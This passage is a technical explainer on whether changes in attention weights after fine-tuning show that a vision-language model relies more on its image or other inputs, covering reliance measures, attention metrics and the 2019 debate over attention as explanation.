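# Can shifts in attention weights show that training changed what a model uses?

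## What are attention weights, and what does it mean for a model to use an input?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. Developers usually train such a model on large amounts of general data first, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task. To learn what fine-tuning changed, researchers often look at attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much one part of the input feeds into the processing of another. If the weights on the image have increased, researchers commonly conclude that the model now relies more on the image.

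In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, by trial and error on four tasks. One was FrozenLake, a game in which the model receives a picture of a grid and must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They also asked the model to count the holes in a picture before and after training, and the trained version (the tuned model) counted better than the original (the base model). Over the same period, the average attention on an image token, relative to the average over all tokens, rose from 0.3397 to 0.3578.

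*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) infers a change in what a model uses from a change in its attention. After training on data selected to make the image matter, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave image tokens a larger share of its attention, and the paper concludes that the training encourages the model to "refer more strongly to visual evidence". The paper also reports a test with misleading text beside the image, which is more direct evidence about use than the attention figures. Knowing what an attention weight is helps explain why.

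### How a model computes attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For images, the vision encoder of a model like Qwen2.5-VL splits the picture into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). Another component converts these vectors into the format the language model uses. The language model then processes the resulting image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence.

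Every token's vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to that vector. The attention block first adds information from other tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token separately and adds the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, appends a token, and starts again. The model generates an answer with written reasoning in this way, one token at a time.

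The attention block consists of parallel units, the attention heads, and each head has four learned matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Suppose a head is updating token $i$, whose current vector is $x_i$. It computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ for that token, and a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ and a value vector $v_j = x_j W_V$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

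$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The query and the key thus act as a matching test, and the function around them, the softmax, turns the match scores into shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Because they are shares, the weight on an image token can rise merely because the match with some word got worse. The sum of the weights on all tokens of the image is the image's attention mass.

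The weights then determine how the head mixes the value vectors:

$$o_i = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j \Big) W_O$$

Token $j$ contributes its value vector, multiplied by its weight and passed through the output matrix. Suppose a head attends over only two tokens, an image patch with a match score of 2 and a word with a score of 0. The softmax gives the patch a weight of 0.88 and the word 0.12. If the patch has the value vector (0.1, 0) and the word has (0, 3), the patch adds 0.09 to the first entry of the mixture and the word adds 0.36 to the second. The word contributes about four times as much to the mixture with about a seventh of the weight. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point that weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

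Stacking layers creates a second complication. By the middle of the network, the vector at a word of the question already contains whatever earlier heads moved there, possibly including the number of holes in the picture. A late layer that attends to "text" may therefore be drawing on information that came from the picture.

### What fine-tuning changes in the matrices

The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce expert demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own responses and a reward signal makes the successful ones more probable (Liu, Wang and colleagues summarise the usual pipeline in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Either kind can change all four attention matrices directly. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA),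 which freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction. The new matrix is $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of rank $r$ and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant.

Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's parameters, while reinforcement learning changes far fewer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged, with the changes spread over nearly all matrices. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a check suited to the 16-bit format in which developers store these models. They found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. They also showed that part of this difference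 arises because the format rounds away very small changes.

For attention, it is more useful to ask which matrices training changes. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning on the model Granite-3.3 changed 5.7% of the value parameters and 5.6% of the output parameters by more than one per cent, compared with 4.4% for queries and 4.6% for keys. These differences are small, and a count of changed parameters does not measure their effect on behaviour. Still, training changed the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on, at least as widely as the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. Changes to the value and output matrices affect attention weights only indirectly, when the altered vectors from one layer are used to compute the queries and keys of the next.

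### Reliance

"Use" needs a definition that does not mention attention, or the question answers itself. Call any identifiable part of the input a source: the image, a retrieved document, the system prompt, the model's own written reasoning. A model's reliance on a source is how much its output changes when the content of the source changes and everything else in the input stays fixed. For a model $M$ and a source $S$,

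$$R_M(S) = \operatorname{average\ over\ inputs\ } x \text{ of } \; D\big(M(x),\, M(x_{S \to S'})\big)$$

where $x_{S \to S'}$ is the same input with other content in place of $S$, and $D$ is some measure of the difference in output, such as the fall in the probability of the original answer. The change due to training is the difference between two such quantities:

$$\Delta R(S) = R_{\text{tuned}}(S) - R_{\text{base}}(S)$$

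For example, suppose the picture has four holes, the replacement picture has six, and the output measure is the probability of the answer "four".

| Model | Original picture | Replacement picture | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Tuned, version A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tuned, version B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Both tuned versions do better on the original picture. Version A's reliance on the image has risen by 0.15. Version B has only become more likely to answer "four", whatever the picture shows, and its reliance on the image has not changed. Higher accuracy on pictures where "four" is usually right would not distinguish the two versions.

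Real models do behave like version B on some questions. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on pictures of familiar subjects, such as the three-striped Adidas logo. All five scored 100% on the unmodified pictures. On altered pictures, such as a logo with a fourth stripe or a bird with a third leg, average accuracy fell to 17.05%, and about three quarters of the answers were the ones that common knowledge would suggest. How much a model relies on a picture also depends on what replaces it. A model that ignores a fourth stripe would presumably still change its answer if a photograph of a dog replaced the logo, so a figure for reliance means little unless we know both the original picture and its replacement.

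Relying more on an input is not always better. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) proposes that a reliable model should change its answer when an edit reverses the fact in question and keep it when the edit leaves that fact alone. If a model's count of holes changes with the colour of the ice, the model relies on the image in the sense defined above, but on the wrong part of it.

### Direct and total effects

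Replacing the image changes everything the model computes from it, including the vectors at the words of the question and any reasoning the model writes. The resulting change in the answer is the image's total effect. The direct effect is the part of that change that comes only through attention to the image tokens from the positions under study, typically the final token, from which the model produces its answer. In principle, one can measure it by changing the image while holding the vectors at all intermediate tokens at their original values.

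The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from the theory of causation, and Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines both in general terms. One of its theorems says that the total effect of a change equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The direct and indirect effects of the same change therefore don't, in general, add up to the total. One simple reason is redundancy. If the number of holes reaches the final token from both the image and the question's words, cutting either route alone may change nothing, even though cutting both may destroy the answer.

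*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which traced how a vision-language model reaches a verdict on safety, shows how far apart the two effects can be. It compared inputs that differed in the image and measured the gap between the verdicts. Blocking the final token from attending to any image token left at least 92% of the gap. Blocking the text after the image from attending to the image left only 24–56%. The image therefore affected the verdict almost entirely through the intervening text. This does not hold for all tasks, since the paper contrasts its result with earlier work on identifying objects.

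Written reasoning lengthens the indirect route. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention to the image was strongest at the start of the reasoning and then declined, and that removing the image tokens after roughly 200 generated tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. Someone who measured only late attention, or only the late direct effect, could conclude that the image did not matter, even though the model had already written what it needed from the image into its own text.

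### Five claims

With these terms in place, the sentence "the tuned model uses the image more" comes apart into five claims:

1. Attention to the image rose. The attention mass on image tokens is higher in the tuned model than in the base model.
2. Information from the image is present inside the model, so that one could recover the number of holes from its internal vectors.
3. The answer depends on the image directly, through attention from the positions under study.
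4. The answer depends on the image by some route or other.
5. Training increased that dependence: $\Delta R(S)$ is above zero.

People who say that a model "uses the image more" usually mean that its answer depends more on the image, but attention measurements alone show only where attention goes. Inferring dependence from attention looks weakest when the model attends to the right place but still answers incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used human annotations of where the evidence lay to compare attention on the relevant region of an image with attention on the rest. The deeper layers favoured the relevant region even when the model answered incorrectly. This shows that well-placed attention does not guarantee that the evidence will decide the answer. The incorrect answers may still have depended on that region, because a model can depend on evidence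 and get it wrong.

Whether a model's internal vectors contain some information is a separate question from whether the model attends to it or uses it. Researchers usually test for the presence of information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. In FrozenLake, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe for the number of holes improved from 80.56% to about 92% in a middle layer of the language model as the model trained. This is evidence that the count became easier to recover from that layer, but the model may not use it to answer. In EzPoints, a card game among their four tasks, a probe on the vision encoder predicted the card values almost perfectly before training, yet the model won only 1.56% of the time. The game also requires arithmetic, so ignoring the cards may not explain all the failures.

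In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context, uses the information present in its vectors. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase. Yet when the researchers removed the directions in the vectors that carried this information, word prediction was no less accurate (94.00% before, 94.21% after). Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.47%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how much a property mattered to word prediction. Their method removes only what a linear classifier can find, at one stage of the network, so phrase boundaries may well matter at an earlier stage. The same caution applies to newer models.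 In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what one may conclude from the presence of information.

Showing that training changed what a model uses requires measurements on the model both before and after tuning. A tuned model that changes its count whenever the picture changes may have done so to the same degree before tuning. The difference between the two models must also be larger than chance variation between training runs would produce.

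### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention map that highlights the holes in the FrozenLake picture is persuasive because it seems to show the model counting them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that a faithful explanation may look odd to us, since a model's method need not resemble a human one.

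Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it. They also show why an explanation's usefulness is not a test of its faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. For the same reason, they rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested, for instance, by erasing those parts and checking whether the output changes.

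In the long debate over whether attention passes such tests, researchers often treated faithfulness as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg think no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful on every input, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree. An attention map might track reliance on inputs closely for one model, or for questions about counting, and poorly elsewhere.

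## How is a shift in attention measured and turned into a claim about use?

A model with 30 layers of 30 heads computes 900 attention weights from the current token to each earlier token. With a 1,000-token input, it computes 900,000 weights for every token it generates. Researchers have to reduce these weights to a few numbers before they can say that attention to the image rose, and the common ways of doing so can give different answers.

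### Measures of attention to a source

The simplest figure is attention mass. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, current token $i$ and source $S$, it is

$$A_i^{\ell,h}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}^{\ell,h}$$

Most studies then average over heads and layers, but they choose different layers. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) averages over all layers. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) uses only the six layers around the one whose attention best picks out the part of the image that holds the evidence. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) instead takes the highest value in any head or layer and treats it as an upper bound on the image's influence. That value is an upper bound only on attention, because influence also depends on the value vectors.

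A source with more tokens tends to receive more mass. If a head spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, an image with 900 of them would have a mass of 0.9, even though the head had no preference for the image. Dividing the mass by the number of tokens in the source, $|S|$, gives the average weight per token. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) used this average, called "attention efficiency", to compare image tokens with other kinds. However, the average weight shrinks as the input gets longer, because the weights sum to 1.

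To correct for this, Liu and colleagues introduced relative attention per token (RAPT), which divides a source's average weight by the average over the whole input. With $n$ tokens in the input, the overall average is $1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{RAPT}_i(S) = \frac{A_i(S)/|S|}{1/n} = \frac{n}{|S|}\,A_i(S)$$

A RAPT of 0.6 means that tokens in the source receive, on average, 60% as much attention as a typical token. The FrozenLake figures of 0.3397 and 0.3578 are RAPT values for the image. Over the same training, Zhang and colleagues measured a fall in the RAPT of text from 2.6979 to 2.6600. If every token counts as either image or text, these figures imply that the image supplied about 72% of the tokens and that its attention mass rose from roughly 24.5% to 25.8%.

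*When Language Overrules* (2025) divides the average attention weight of text tokens by that of non-text tokens. Irrelevant tokens can distort any such per-token measure. If someone adds 300 irrelevant tokens to a 100-token document and the model ignores them, the document's average weight per token falls by three quarters, even though the useful passage receives as much attention as before.

### Distances between attention maps

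Other studies measure how far apart the attention of the base model and the tuned model is. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a single head and a single current token, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(a^{\text{base}} \,\|\, a^{\text{tuned}}) = \sum_j a_j^{\text{base}} \log \frac{a_j^{\text{base}}}{a_j^{\text{tuned}}}$$

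The shift in attention is averaged over all positions and test inputs. The layer averages ranged from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but from about 0 to 1 in the larger Llama-2-7B, so fine-tuning changed attention far more in the smaller model.

A second option is the Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, prove that the distance between two sets of attention weights lies between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. It reaches $\sqrt{2}$ only when each set puts all its weight on a single token and the two tokens differ.

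Neither distance indicates whether attention to the image rose or fell. Suppose a head's weights change from 0.2 on an image token and 0.8 on a word to 0.5 on each. The L2 distance is 0.42, and it would be the same for the reverse change. A distance can also be above zero when the image's attention mass is unchanged, if attention has moved from one image patch to another. A claim that attention to the image increased therefore needs a signed measure, such as the change in mass.

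### From attention to use in three studies

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* starts from a measure called visual information gain (VIG). For a question $Q$, an image $I$ and a reference answer $A$,

$$\mathrm{VIG} = \log \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid Q, I)}$$

where PPL is perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts the answer. For the version without the image, the researchers blurred the picture until its content was gone. One reference answer described a white cat on the floor beside its bowl. The gain was 0.923 with the matching picture, 0.409 with a cat of another colour and −0.520 with a dog.

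The researchers used VIG to choose training data for LLaVA-1.5 7B. They kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain and, within those, trained only on the words that the image helped to predict. They compared this model with the standard LLaVA-1.5 7B, which started from the same point but trained on all the data. On a subset of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, attention to the image was higher than in the standard model in every layer, and the increase was largest in the middle layers. Two other models showed the same pattern, which the paper describes as "demonstrating improved visual grounding regardless of model scale or architecture". The paper does not state how many photographs the researchers used, or whether the models being compared processed the same text.

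In the test with misleading text, the researchers paired each image with a false description that pointed to a wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy without false text | Accuracy with false text | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LLaVA-1.5 7B | 77.9% | 32.1% | 41.2% |
| Trained on selected data | 78.2% | 42.3% | 54.1% |

Training on selected data made the model less likely to follow false text. It also reduced hallucination. On one benchmark, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.93% to 47.00%. But the misleading-text test changes the text and keeps the image fixed, so it directly measures reliance on the text. VIG tests reliance on the image more directly, by measuring how much worse a model predicts an answer when the image is blurred. The researchers computed VIG only before this stage of training, to select data. Computing it for both finished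 models would have come close to measuring $\Delta R$ for the image.

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to strengthen a model's use of images through reinforcement learning. The model first describes the picture in writing, then reasons and answers. In a second pass it receives the question and its own description without the picture, and it earns an extra reward if it still answers correctly. The paper reports that, after training, attention was higher in layers 0–7 (peaking at +10.2% in layer 6) and layers 14–27 (peaking at +9.2% in layer 20), but lower in layers 8–13. It takes the early increase to show that "the model learns to extract richer low-level visual features earlier in the network", and the late one to show "enhanced visual re-engagement".

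These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as differences "via L2 distance", but an L2 distance cannot be negative, and the paper does not explain how it obtained a decrease. It may have computed the L2 length of each model's attention vector over the image and subtracted one from the other. The result could be negative, but its sign would partly reflect how concentrated the attention was. For example, four patches with weights of 0.1 each have a total mass of 0.4 and an L2 length of 0.2. If three of those weights fall to zero and the fourth rises to 0.3, the total mass falls to 0.3 while the length rises to 0.3.

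The sample size is also unclear, because the paper mentions 1,000 sampled images and then an average over "all 50 samples". The figure's caption attributes the change to the ViT, the vision encoder, but the text describes output generation in the late layers, which fits the language model better.

Besides attention, *Vision-SR1* offers two kinds of behavioural evidence. On ViLP, a benchmark with some images that contradict what the question's wording suggests, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.1% to 52.6%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers had already reached 51.3%, so the reward for good descriptions added only 1.3 points. The researchers also counted how often the model answered correctly after writing a description too poor to support the answer, and treated these cases as language shortcuts. For the 7B model, they report an average of 9.8% with the description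 reward and 10.1% without it, but the unweighted mean of their seven benchmark figures is 8.7% in both cases. The measure is also doubtful because the model can still attend to the picture while it answers, so a poor description does not show that it ignored the picture.

The third study, *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025), concerns retrieved text. It used models in which each layer has several alternative feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. It trained only the routers, on questions that came with a passage of text. The four attention matrices stayed frozen, so any change in attention weights had to come from changes in the matrices' input vectors.

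They measured the attention mass on the passage from the last token of the prompt, averaged over heads, and then took the relative change in each layer:

$$\mathrm{CAG}^{\ell} = \operatorname{average\ over\ inputs\ of} \; \frac{A_{\text{tuned}}^{\ell} - A_{\text{base}}^{\ell}}{A_{\text{base}}^{\ell}}$$

In the middle and deep layers, attention to the passage increased, especially to the words that contained the answer. The increase is relative, so a rise in attention mass from 0.02 to 0.03 counts as 50%, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 counts as 25%. The researchers concluded that the experts chosen by the trained routers "effectively recalibrate the model's focus toward the most relevant parts of the context". They also hypothesized that the model "thinks twice", first scanning the passage and then narrowing in on the answer.

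The behavioural evidence here is much stronger than in *Vision-SR1*. The passages in NQ-Swap contain substituted answers that conflict with what a model may remember. In one of the paper's sample prompts, an astronaut called Paul takes the first steps on the Moon. After router training, OLMoE-1B-7B's answers exactly matched the substituted ones 76.4% of the time, up from 28.1%. A model could hardly produce such answers without the passage. But exact matches also rose from 26.6% to 80.5% on SQuAD, which uses ordinary passages, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected short form.

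Bai and colleagues also disabled the experts that the trained routers chose most often, and exact matches on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2%. Disabling the same number of the original experts caused a smaller drop. This shows that the chosen experts matter for the task, but not that they work by raising attention. The paper's evidence for that link is a correlation of 0.95 between the increase in attention to the answer and the increase in accuracy. The models compared differed in how many layers had trained routers, and more training could raise attention and accuracy separately. Router training even improved accuracy on MemoTrap, a test that needs no passage, from 56.6% to 89.0%.

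### Longer and different answers

An image supplies a fixed number of tokens, while the answer grows by one token at every step. Raghu and Pandev point out that the growing text competes with the image for attention. They tested three models on three benchmarks and found that the image had less attention mass at the end of the answer than at the start of the reasoning in at least 94.3% of cases. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* describes a similar decline by saying that the model "appears to rely increasingly on previously generated textual tokens". Some decline can occur simply because the number of text tokens grows.

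Suppose an input has 500 image tokens and 100 question tokens. In the sum at the bottom of the softmax, each image token contributes 1 and each text token contributes 3, whether it belongs to the question or to the answer. Training changes none of these numbers. After $t$ tokens of the answer, the attention mass on the image is

$$A(\text{image}) = \frac{500}{500 + 3(100 + t)}$$

The base model writes 100 tokens and the tuned model writes 400. At the last token of each answer, the measures come out as follows:

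| Measure | Base model, 100 tokens | Tuned model, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the image | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Average weight per image token | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| RAPT of the image | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average text weight divided by average image weight | 3 | 3 |

The image loses almost half its attention mass only because the answer grew longer. RAPT also falls, despite its correction for length, because the added text tokens attract more attention than the average token. The ratio in the last row stays the same only because the example assumes that answer tokens and question tokens attract attention equally. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over the whole answer, which would narrow the gap here but not close it, with the image's mean mass at 0.53 for the base model and 0.38 for the tuned one.

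Attention to the image will seem to rise if training shortens the answers. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* gives an example in which both versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B are asked whether an aeroplane is taking off or landing. The standard version gives a hedged answer of 87 words, while the version trained on selected data answers in eight. If the researchers measured attention on each model's own answers, shorter answers could account for part of the increase they found.

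*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* cuts every output to its first 250 tokens to handle unequal lengths, but the two models may still write different things within those tokens. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) sorts generated tokens into those for taking in visual information and those for reasoning, based on the balance of attention between image and text. This suggests how much attention can vary from word to word. Suppose both models give the image an attention mass of 0.4 when writing a descriptive word and 0.2 when writing any other word. If descriptive words make up 20% of the base model's answer and 50% of the tuned model's, the average rises from 0.24 to 0.30. *Vision-SR1* is vulnerable to this problem if it measured attention on generated text, because its training rewards the model for describing the picture.

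### Averages over heads and layers

An average over heads can hide large changes. If one head's attention to the image falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.5, their average stays at 0.35. The output may still change a lot, because the two heads pass on different information. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning and found that attention to rare words generally rose in layers 8–19 and fell in later layers, but individual heads within a layer differed sharply.

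The measurement also depends on which layers are used. Raghu and Pandev found that the layers whose attention best located the relevant part of the image were 0–5 in two Qwen models but 15–20 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Averaging over the same layers in every model would include the informative layers in some models and miss them in others.

### Comparing both models on identical text

To remove the effects of length and wording, researchers can give both models the same image, question and written answer, and record the attention weights at every position without letting either model generate anything. Bai and colleagues avoid the problem in a simpler way, by measuring at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. Either way, the useful result is the signed change in mass for each head in each layer, averaged over the chosen positions $T$:

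$$\Delta A^{\ell,h}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \Big( A_{i,\text{tuned}}^{\ell,h}(S) - A_{i,\text{base}}^{\ell,h}(S) \Big)$$

The choice of text can affect the result, because one model may write an answer the other never would, so it is safer to repeat the comparison on an answer from each model.

Measurements on each model's own answers are still useful for describing ordinary use. In the worked example, the tuned model's attention mass on the image is 0.45 at the end of the base model's answer and 0.25 at the end of its own. The entire fall of 0.20 occurs because the tuned model's answer is longer, and training has not changed how the model divides its attention over a given text.

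## What did the debate over attention as explanation establish?

Recording both models' attention on identical text makes the weights comparable, but it doesn't show that the weights track what a model uses. Researchers in language processing have argued about whether they do since 2019. Before then, many had presented heat maps of attention as explanations of a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for that output.

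The 2019 papers mostly tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries information along as it goes. A common version, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so the vector $h_t$ at each word can contain information from the whole text. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model makes its prediction $\hat{y}$ from the weighted sum:

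$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Such a model has only one set of attention weights for each text, and they act one step before the output. If attention weights explain any model's predictions, they ought to explain this one's.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention shows which words matter, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared attention's rankings with those from two other measures. The first was the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was the leave-one-out effect, the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which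 is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

For contrast, they also trained a simple averaging model, in which the vector at each word depends on that word alone. Some of their mean correlations with attention were as follows:

| Texts | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
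|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hospital records without diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Puzzles that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all of Jain and Wallace's datasets, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging model. They suspected that the BiLSTM's correlations were lower because its vectors mix information from different words. A high weight on the vector at "waste" may therefore not be a high weight on information from "waste".

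"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out effects, but did not treat either as the truth about importance. It also acknowledged that a long tail of irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, and on average those two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Attention could still pick out the few most important words correctly and disagree with the other measures only about the rest.

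In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They examined whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In 84–90% of cases, neither removal changed the decision in models that attended over the sentences of a text. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest weight.

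Serrano and Smith next removed vectors one after another until the decision flipped. If a ranking correctly puts the most important vectors first, few removals should be needed. Removing vectors in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them at random, but an order based on gradients usually did better still. In all 16 models they tested whose vectors mixed information from several words or sentences, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and decisions flipped after far fewer removals.

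Serrano and Smith's findings support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. They thought a recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few informative words over the vectors of many others, so removing the vectors with the highest weights leaves much of the evidence in place. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and warned that models with many heads or several layers of attention might behave differently. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the same problem could well arise in them.

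### Different weights with the same prediction

In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the word vectors fixed. In one example, a model correctly judged a film review negative, giving it a score of 0.01, and attended mainly to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace then searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They found one that emphasized "was" and still gave a score of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

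Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of attention weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many texts, they found alternative weights whose divergence from the model's original weights was near this maximum, even though the search allowed predicted probabilities in classification tasks to change by no more than 0.01. The main exception was the task of recognising patients with diabetes from hospital records. When the patient did have diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction. They conjectured that a few highly indicative words decided these cases.

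Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, and Jain and Wallace had overwritten that component's output separately for each text. They had therefore not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Second, alternative weights were easy to find, because an average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

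Their second reason was that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation". The model still used the weights it computed, even if other weights might have led to the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had foreseen both objections, conceding that the model might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations. In the latter case, they thought a model should highlight all of them.

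Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own, using BiLSTMs on six of the original classification tasks. They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models that gave every word equal weight. They scored the models by F1, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They excluded the last two tasks from further tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, the most striking figures in the table above, had come from the newsgroup posts, where attention hardly helps.

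The second test was to train the same model with eight different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, changing only the seed led to quite different attention weights, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found distant alternatives for these patients. On short film reviews (the SST dataset), attention varied little from seed to seed.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processed every word in isolation. If the weights reflected only the quirks of the BiLSTM, they should not have helped another model. The F1 scores were:

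| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it had learned itself. This is good evidence that the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but weaker evidence about which words the BiLSTM relied on, because weights can be useful to one model without reflecting how another made its predictions.

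The adversary in the last row was the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, $a$, to give the same predictions as the original model, $b$, with attention weights as different as possible. For each text it minimised

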